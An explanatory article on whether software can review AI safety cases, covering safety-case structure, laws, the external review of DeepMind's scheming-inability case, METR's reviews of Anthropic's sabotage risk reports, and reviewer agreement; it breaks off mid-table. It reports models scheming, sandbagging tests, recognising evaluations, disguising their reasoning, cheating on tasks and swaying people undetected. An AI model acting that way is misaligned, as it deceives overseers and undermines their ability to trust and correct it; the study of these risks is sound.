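# Can software review AI developers' safety cases as well as senior experts do?

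## What is a safety case, and who reviews the ones AI developers write?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, railways and aircraft for decades, and some of the companies that build advanced AI models now write them too. Senior reviewers, specialists with long experience of judging safety cases, are best placed to decide whether the argument holds. There are few of them, and a careful review can take a team months. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how much of the work software could do, and whether it would reach the same judgements as the specialists.

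### The parts of a safety case

An invented example will serve. A company has built a chat assistant called Larch and wants to release it worldwide. The company worries that somebody will ask Larch for help in making a chemical weapon. It has trained Larch to refuse such requests, and it has added a filter, a separate program that reads each answer before the user does and blocks the harmful ones. The safety case runs like this:

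- Top claim: Larch is safe enough to release worldwide as a chat assistant, meaning that at most 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a chemical weapon will get a usable answer.
- Sub-claim A: Larch refuses at least 98 in 100 such requests.
- Evidence for A: the company's chemists sent Larch 1,000 test requests, and Larch refused 990.
- Sub-claim B: the filter blocks at least 95 in 100 of the harmful answers that Larch does give.
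- Evidence for B: the chemists ran 400 harmful answers through the filter, which blocked 392.
- Defeater: the chemists wrote all 1,000 test requests in English, and Larch will have users in dozens of languages.

A claim is a statement the writer wants the reader to believe, evidence is the facts offered to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two, which here is a multiplication. A usable answer reaches a user only if Larch doesn't refuse the request and the filter doesn't block the answer. At worst, Larch answers 2 in 100 requests and the filter misses 5 in 100 of those answers, so a usable answer gets through for 1 in 1,000 requests (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). Both test results were somewhat better than the sub-claims require, which leaves room for luck in the sample. The calculation also holds only if the filter does as well on the answers Larch gives as it did on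 the chemists' 400.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of argument. Larch's defeater concerns the evidence for sub-claim A, which is accurate but covers fewer languages than the claim does. If Larch refused only 80 in 100 requests in an untested language, the result for those users would be 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the company's own limit. The company could repeat the tests in more languages or limit the claim to an English-language release. It could also acknowledge the doubt without resolving it, and a reviewer would then have to judge whether the safety case still holds.

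Writers usually draw a safety case as a tree, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three terms just defined. An argument box links Larch's top claim to the two sub-claims below it, and the evidence goes at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws much the same tree but calls a claim a goal, the reasoning a strategy, and a piece of evidence a solution. It also adds boxes for context (the worldwide release) and assumptions. Readers of either drawing can see at a glance if a claim has nothing beneath it. They would not spot Larch's flaw that way, because its tree is complete and the flaw is in the content of one box.

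The same form of argument works for properties other than safety, such as security and reliability, and all such documents are called assurance cases.

### From reactors to language models

The safety case developed in British heavy industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament required nuclear sites to be licensed, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants in writing to a state inspectorate. The explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people, led to a similar duty offshore, and the duty was extended to railways in 1994. The best-known failure of a safety case was in aviation, which had also adopted the practice. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft and its crew of fourteen over Afghanistan, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors that the people responsible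 for checking it had let through.

AI developers and government AI institutes took an interest in safety cases from about 2024. A safety case can support a developer's own decisions, make independent review possible, and inform users and regulators about the risk of a release, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In the safety case named in that title, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

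Most of the safety documents that developers publish are not safety cases, though the names are easy to confuse. A safety framework is a company's standing set of rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for, which results would alarm it, and what it will then do. Larch's framework, for example, might contain the rule that no model goes on sale before chemists have tested it. A system card (or model card) comes out with a particular model and reports the test results, so Larch's would include the figure of 990 refusals in 1,000. A risk report gives the developer's overall assessment of how much danger its models pose and why. It is the closest of the three to a safety case, and a good one may contain most of the same reasoning, but only a safety case has to set out every claim with its evidence, so that a reader can follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the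 model is "safe enough".

The missing chain matters because test results already contain judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the view that the model could have done the task and declined to. That choice is cautious and defensible, since it risks overstating Astra's capabilities rather than understating them, but OpenAI had no duty to mark it as a judgement.

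### Who reviews these documents

The first reviewers work for the developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines test results and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, British MPs who took evidence from developers in 2026 heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

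Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations worldwide work as outside evaluators. Much of their work is testing models, which produces evidence for a safety case. Fewer people review the argument built on that evidence. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does both, and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

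These evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, though it takes no other payment from them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR he doubted that full separation is possible, since anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

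Governments have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and does research, but it relies on developers' consent, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave it no access to the model Mythos 5.1 before release. Its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Professional auditors, the last group, are only now gaining a legal role.

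### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The new laws mostly require developers to produce documents. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley lists the common duties in California, New York and the European Union as transparency reports, system or model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports, but does not list safety cases.

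California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

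Two newer Californian laws cover those who check AI developers' work. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verification bodies, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for compulsory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals include licences for auditors, and the state, rather than the developer, might choose the auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators have not yet enacted any of these recommendations.

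New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses the same template as the other two states' laws and adds an annual independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

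Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits, the first that any American law has required of such developers. Because they check compliance, an auditor who finds that Larch's maker tested the model as its framework required, and published the results on time, could pass the company without asking whether tests in English support a worldwide release. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation of models. It is unclear whether the Illinois audits will fill that gap once they begin.

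The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures, including an accord in which six large companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Congress could still undo the Illinois duty. One version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new auditing requirements on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should stand.

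The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories are asked to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but Martino Lena reads the Code as leaving them wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. The AI Office can therefore obtain the documents but may have no agreed standard for judging the reasoning in them.

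The UK has no statute on advanced AI models. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to require that verification. If Parliament agreed, developers would have to substantiate their safety claims before deploying high-risk systems, which would come close to a legal duty to write a safety case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* offers companies AISI's help with evaluation. He has not announced a bill to compel companies.

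### Why reviewers want tools

If even some of these proposals pass, the demand for review will grow much faster than the supply of reviewers. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, or about four person-months on one argument about one kind of risk. Even working full time, they would have needed nearly three weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra and received four. Under a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The documents are also long. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 already ran to about 120 pages.

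Software might relieve this pressure in three ways, which call for very different levels of trust.

A tool can assist a reviewer by suggesting defeaters for Larch's safety case, while she still examines the whole case herself. In this role, a tool that flagged the English-only tests half the time would be useful, provided that it did not raise too many false alarms and she kept looking for problems herself.

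Using the tool to screen documents is riskier than using it as an assistant. If it reads a hundred documents and picks twenty for a person to study, nobody looks at the other eighty. If Larch's case is among those eighty, nobody catches the flaw. Although the tool was useful as an assistant, as a screener it would let through half the cases of this kind.

Software that replaced the reviewer's verdict would have to do even more. Besides finding that the chemists tested only in English, it would have to decide whether that gap undermines the top claim entirely or only weakens it, whether a narrower release would be acceptable, and whether the 1-in-1,000 limit was sensible in the first place. A developer or regulator would then act on its answer without a specialist reviewing it first.

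## What does an expert reviewer do with a safety case?

A reviewer has to work out what the argument is before she can judge whether it holds. Tim Kelly, the University of York engineer behind much of GSN, split the job into four steps at a workshop in 2007. The steps now belong to the standard guidance on the notation, in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) and its successor, SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers.)

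### Kelly's four steps

The reviewer first works out the argument by identifying its claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. In a GSN diagram each has its own kind of box, so she mostly just has to check that the writer used the boxes properly. In a long prose document, this step can take up much of the review. SCSC compares it to industrial archaeology, and *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search for the argument often send back comments on the presentation before they can review the content.

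Next she checks the argument's form for unsupported claims, evidence that isn't connected to any claim, and circular reasoning. Larch's safety case would pass this check. Finding these faults requires knowing the notation but not chemistry or AI, and SCSC suggests that tools could do some of the checking.

The third step is to check that the document contains enough information. Larch's reviewer might ask what makes an answer "usable", since a trained chemist could use a hint that wouldn't help a novice. She might also ask where the 400 harmful answers came from. For this step she needs to know something about the subject to notice when an ordinary-looking word needs a definition. If the company cannot explain, she may do best to stop there, because she could easily mistake an unclear argument for a weak one.

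Only then does she criticise the argument. Safety arguments are inductive, which means that the evidence can make the conclusion probable but can't prove it, so she has to decide whether the support is strong enough. SCSC lists six things to look at:

- Coverage: does the evidence cover the whole claim? Larch's English-only tests do not.
- Dependency: are the separate strands of support really independent? If one disguised form of words gets a request past Larch's training and the answer past the filter, both defences fail together, and the company can't simply multiply their failure rates.
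- Definition: is the claim too narrow or too loose? Nobody can base a release on a claim that a system is safe on Tuesdays.
- Directness: does the evidence bear on the claim itself? Proof that the chemists followed an approved procedure is only indirect support for a claim about how often Larch refuses.
- Relevance: does the evidence concern this system? Tests of last year's Larch may not hold for this year's.
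- Robustness: how far could the results shift before the claim failed? Larch refused 990 requests where the claim needs 980, which leaves a small margin.

SCSC adds an audit of the evidence to Kelly's four steps. The reviewer opens the test records, checks that the 990 refusals are there, and asks whether competent people ran the tests. She also looks for facts that the writer left out, which can count against the safety case in two ways. A rebuttal contradicts a claim, for example if an outside laboratory got five usable answers from 1,000 requests to Larch. An undercutting fact breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, Larch's 990 refusals could be genuine but give little support to the conclusion if Larch had recognised the chemists' questions as a test.

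SCSC orders the steps by difficulty as well as necessity. The later steps are harder because they take more than knowing the rules of a notation, which a reviewer can learn from a manual. To criticise an argument, she has to know how systems of this kind fail and how much testing would be enough. To find what is missing, she has to know things that aren't in the document and that no manual could list in full in advance. She also has to judge which doubts to leave alone, since anyone with enough imagination can undercut any inductive argument.

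### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The outside review of Google DeepMind's case shows the later steps in practice. The six reviewers described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind and used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining assurance cases that requires a search for defeaters. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, devised the method with the computer scientist John Rushby, so the paper's favourable view of it is not independent.

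DeepMind argues that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

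#### The first reading

After a week spent on the method, all six reviewers read the safety case and wrote down their doubts separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Between them, they noticed that the safety case was incomplete and raised many of the concerns that six more weeks of structured work would develop. Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety assurance tended to notice more at this stage. The paper gives no figures for this, and six reviewers are too few to establish a pattern, but it is what we would expect from Kelly's ordering.

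At the end, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although the ability might be partial. Another was that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.

#### Scope and system

The reviewers began the structured work with the wording of the top claim. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

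The safety case also did not describe the whole system around the model. The reviewers wrote their own description, with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts and stores memories, the tools the model can use, and the monitors that watch it. DeepMind had tested only one component, the language model. The other ten matter because they can supply an ability that the model lacks. For example, a model that could not work out for itself how its developer monitors it might read a description of the monitoring in a file an employee gave it.

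The reviewers then worked out how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and developed four routes in detail. Two weaken the company's defences, which a later model could exploit. A misaligned model might plant flaws in safety software, or staff might rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understood their own systems. The other two lead to harm directly, through a misaligned model's actions or an employee's mistake. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding assistant wide permissions, a colleague approves its changes without noticing that they make failures more likely, and Google Cloud goes down for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. Stealth might help a model do this, but the scenario doesn't require it.

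#### The counter-examples

If severe harm does not require great stealth, the first half of DeepMind's argument fails, so the reviewers looked for real cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without hiding anything. They put most weight on two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

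CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, while its argument concerns a model that intends harm. But a model could submit the same kind of faulty change on purpose, and it might need no more stealth than the engineers did. DeepMind's claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm looks hard to defend after CrowdStrike.

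The reviewers also checked the support DeepMind offered for that claim. The diagram labels this support "threat modelling and examples", but in the text they found only a short passage comparing AI systems with human employees, and no examples.

#### Weighing the tests

Two reviewers then assessed how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking how much more they would expect those results if the claim were true than if it were false. A reviewer can express this as a ratio of probabilities, but these two used verbal grades because they judged the numbers too subjective and many of the tests overlapped. There were five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, neutral and disconfirmation.

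The results moderately confirmed the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show great stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tests. They only weakly confirmed the claims the safety case depends on, that the model lacks these abilities in real use. Larch's 990 refusals would probably be graded the same way, as moderate confirmation for requests in English and weak confirmation for a worldwide release.

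The details of the tests explain the low grades. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one puzzle, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a settings file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in all. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to get forbidden content past an automatic detector. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they made little direct use of the grades.

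#### Defeaters and counter-cases

A separate check of the logic found twenty defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither measured the remaining risk from those ten nor explained why it was acceptable. Deciding that an acknowledged doubt is too serious to leave open takes a different skill from spotting it.

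Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases. A counter-case is a full argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion, which is a more modest aim than showing that harm will occur. The three concerned DeepMind's reliance on:

- Tests of behaviour. A model might deliberately do badly in a test, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically aim for failure probabilities of about one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside alone.
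- Human oversight. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and tired or hurried reviewers miss things. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
- Evidence about the product alone. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it.

The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps for a document that might support a deployment decision. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly. They applied a demanding standard, judging what may have been a research paper as if a release depended on it. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the writers' natural bias towards thinking it safe. They remarked that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the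 document early and asked for the missing material, much as in Kelly's method.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had the access that the DeepMind reviewers lacked. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports assess whether its models might act of their own accord in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Each report contains general claims about the model and discusses eight or nine specific routes to harm.

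#### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the full, unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and unpublished test data. It also answered questions in writing and in calls. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, then interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers. The interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify some of what Anthropic supplied, such as its estimates of the computing power behind each model.

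The checklist led to the most instructive finding, which concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If so, people could look for bad intentions in the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. That is less reassuring if training has taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reviewer could not have found this by reading the original report, however closely, because the company did not yet know it.

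METR rated the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information for each major claim, and recorded whether it agreed. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims and recognise tests "instinctively", without writing down that it was doing so. Anthropic's assessment of the model's aims would then be less reliable than the company thought. METR still considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

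#### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed a similar course. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was less comfortable with the argument this time. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. METR marked its position on that claim as "Uncertain", because the model might know when it is being tested and people had already seen it misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

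METR gathered some of that evidence itself. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, its staff found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although they had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR's second objection concerned a survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR noticed in the model's system card that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and considered the survey too weak a basis for ruling out dangerous abilities in any case.

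METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It acknowledges that it would otherwise have been less confident. This is a sensible reason, but it isn't part of Anthropic's argument, and nobody could have given it before the release. An expert can therefore judge a system more favourably than the safety case written for it, so anyone comparing a tool with experts needs to know which of the two judgements the tool should match.

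#### Changes during the reviews, and later work

Both reviews led to changes in the documents. An earlier draft of the October review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version lists nine minor and three significant. In March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. It withdrew or downgraded others after private explanations that are not in the risk report, so a careful reader of the report alone could still reasonably raise them. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions.

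Anthropic kept some control over publication. In October it checked the review for confidential material and changed nothing. In March it had a general right to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

Later in the year, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR again doubted evidence from surveys, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and add to the risk, well before it automated that research completely. The review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.

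### What each step requires

The table applies the steps from all these reviews to Larch. "Form" means checks that need only the safety case and the rules for writing one. "Outside facts" covers knowledge of the field as well as records, tests and answers from the developer. "Sufficiency" means judging whether the support is good enough. The boundaries between these categories are rough, and a well-drawn diagram would move some of the work towards the first column.

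| Review step | A question about Larch | Form | Outside facts | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the argument | What does the company claim, and on what evidence? | Yes | No | No |
| Check the form | Does every claim have something beneath it? | Yes | No | No |
| Check that it says enough | What makes an answer "usable"? | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Settle purpose and scope | Will the company use this document to decide on the release? | Partly | Yes | Partly |
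| Criticise the argument | Do tests in English support a worldwide release? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Audit the evidence | Do the test records show 990 refusals? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Model the system | Can Larch search the web or remember earlier chats? | No | Yes | No |
| Trace routes to harm | Could somebody split a request into harmless-looking parts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look for counter-examples | Have similar filters failed elsewhere? | No | Yes | Partly |
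| Weigh the evidence | Would 990 refusals be surprising if the claim were false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Build a counter-case | What is the best argument that the release is not yet justified? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Question the developer | Did Larch see similar test questions during training? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reach a verdict | Is 1 in 1,000 an acceptable limit, and has the company shown that Larch meets it? | No | Yes | Yes |

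## How far do expert reviewers agree with one another?

Most steps in a review call for judgement, so two experts can follow the same method and reach different answers. If that happens often, senior reviewers have no single judgement for software to match. Few researchers have measured agreement on safety cases directly. There is better data on scientific peer review, where experts also judge whether a long technical argument is good enough.

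### Agreement beyond chance

Observed agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers give the same judgement. It can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 in 100 safety cases and choose them at random, without reading any. On average they would both pass 81 in 100 and both fail 1 in 100, so they would agree 82% of the time. That 82% is chance agreement, and kappa measures how far real reviewers improve on it:

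kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top of the fraction is how much the reviewers improved on chance, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. If the two reviewers read the documents and agreed on 91 in 100, they would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa would be 0.5. A negative kappa means that reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict.

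### How two reviewers scored the same defeaters

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a project that used the language model GPT-4 to write defeaters for two assurance cases. One was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Human reviewers then scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it lies in the assurance case, and why it matters. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

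One cruise-control defeater, for example, was a doubt about radar and machine-learning software whose internal workings nobody had analysed. It got 1 for "What" because it was vague, 0 for "Where" because it referred to no particular claim, and 2 for "Why" because people who don't understand how a system works may not foresee how it will fail.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far two of the reviewers agreed. On the "Why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, the two gave the same score 42 times, so observed agreement was 42/75, or 0.56. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer used each score:

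| Score for "Why" | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (missing or unusable) | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 / 75 = 0.01 |
| 1 (generic) | 19 | 24 | 19 × 24 / 75 = 6.08 |
| 2 (specific and reasonable) | 55 | 50 | 55 × 50 / 75 = 36.67 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 42.76 |

Chance alone would produce nearly 43 matches, or 0.57 of the 75. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. The two experts agreed on more than half of the defeaters, but no more often than they would have if each had randomly shuffled their scores among the defeaters.

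Kappa is so low because both reviewers gave most defeaters a 2, which makes matches likely by chance. If they had used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been one third, and the same 42 matches would have given a kappa of 0.34. A low kappa can be unfair to reviewers, because if nearly every defeater deserved a 2, they would have had little opportunity to show they could tell a good reason from a weak one.

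That excuse doesn't apply to the cruise-control reviewers. Their totals imply that they both gave a 1 to the same five or six defeaters, and we would expect six by chance. So when one reviewer considered a reason generic, the other was no more likely than usual to agree.

Kappa in this basic form also counts a 1 against a 2 as a complete disagreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-advice chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and their agreement was higher on a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring scores. Such a measure would not help here, because almost all the scores were 1s and 2s. Judging from the totals, kappa would still be between −0.04 and 0.02 with half credit for neighbouring scores.

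The other five kappas were higher, though none was high:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | CERN (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

In both assurance cases, the reviewers agreed most on "Where" and least on "Why". Scoring "Where" mainly means checking whether the defeater points to a particular claim, which is close to a check of form, while scoring "Why" requires judging whether a reason is good. The pattern fits Kelly's view that the later steps of a review are harder, but it comes from a single pair of reviewers. Rohlinger and colleagues also report kappas as low as −0.50 for a subset of defeaters chosen because the reviewers had disagreed about them, so those figures don't measure how often reviewers agree in general.

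The two reviewers disagreed about which of the cruise-control reasons were specific and reasonable, but their totals were similar, at 73% and 67%. Viger reports that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts. An overall figure like that can be fairly stable even if the scores of individual defeaters are not. The individual scores matter more to someone training software on them, as Rohlinger and colleagues went on to do.

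These reviewers scored doubts that a language model had already written. They rated how informative each doubt was, and Viger calls informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful defeater. Their scores don't show whether two people who read the same safety case would notice the same problems.

### Do two readers find the same faults?

The most direct evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), a study of the kinds of faulty reasoning that occur in real safety cases. Two of the researchers independently read three safety cases, marked each passage that seemed fallacious and noted why. They used two readers to find more faults, not to test consistency, but they published separate counts for each reader, so the overlap can be calculated by subtraction.

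The first safety case supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. The second was an argument that a clay formation in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely. The third was a preliminary argument for managing European airspace as a whole.

| Safety case | Faults marked by reader A | Faults marked by reader B | Marked by both | Different faults in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
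| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two readers marked 46 different faults across the three documents. They agreed on eight of these, or about one in six. In the aircraft-separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap.

The totals also depend on how each reader treated repeats. The aircraft-separation case repeats one kind of faulty inference 15 times. Reader B marked every instance, while reader A marked the first few and then stopped. If we count the repeated inference once, reader A found 12 faults and reader B found four, and only one of the 15 different faults was on both lists. The result of comparing two lists of flaws can therefore change a good deal depending on what counts as one flaw.

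The readers also differed in background. Reader A had more experience of logic and argument, and found a greater variety of faults. Neither reader needed specialist knowledge of air traffic or nuclear waste, since Greenwell and colleagues had picked documents that outsiders could follow. The study can't show whether senior reviewers would overlap more, because they know which faults matter in their field, or less, because each knows a different part of it.

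A small overlap also suggests that both readers missed faults. In the whole-airspace case, reader A found four of reader B's eight faults. If A finds half of all faults, A's ten imply about 20 in total, six more than the two readers found together. This estimate assumes that every marked fault is real and that all faults are equally easy to notice, and both assumptions are doubtful. When the readers compared notes, they decided that one of the three faults marked in the radioactive-waste case was sound reasoning.

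The two readers agreed more on broader questions. Both found the radioactive-waste case the most convincing of the three, and both saw a serious gap in the whole-airspace case. That case argued that the airspace would be safe because each region was safe, but it didn't consider what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft to the next.

### Verdicts in scientific peer review

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether two groups of experts accept the same papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers took about a tenth of the submitted papers and sent each one to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and a chair who recommended acceptance or rejection. In 2021, the committees did not know about the experiment. No comparable study has had two teams independently decide whether to accept the same set of safety cases.

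Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results, from which the formula above gives the kappas:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
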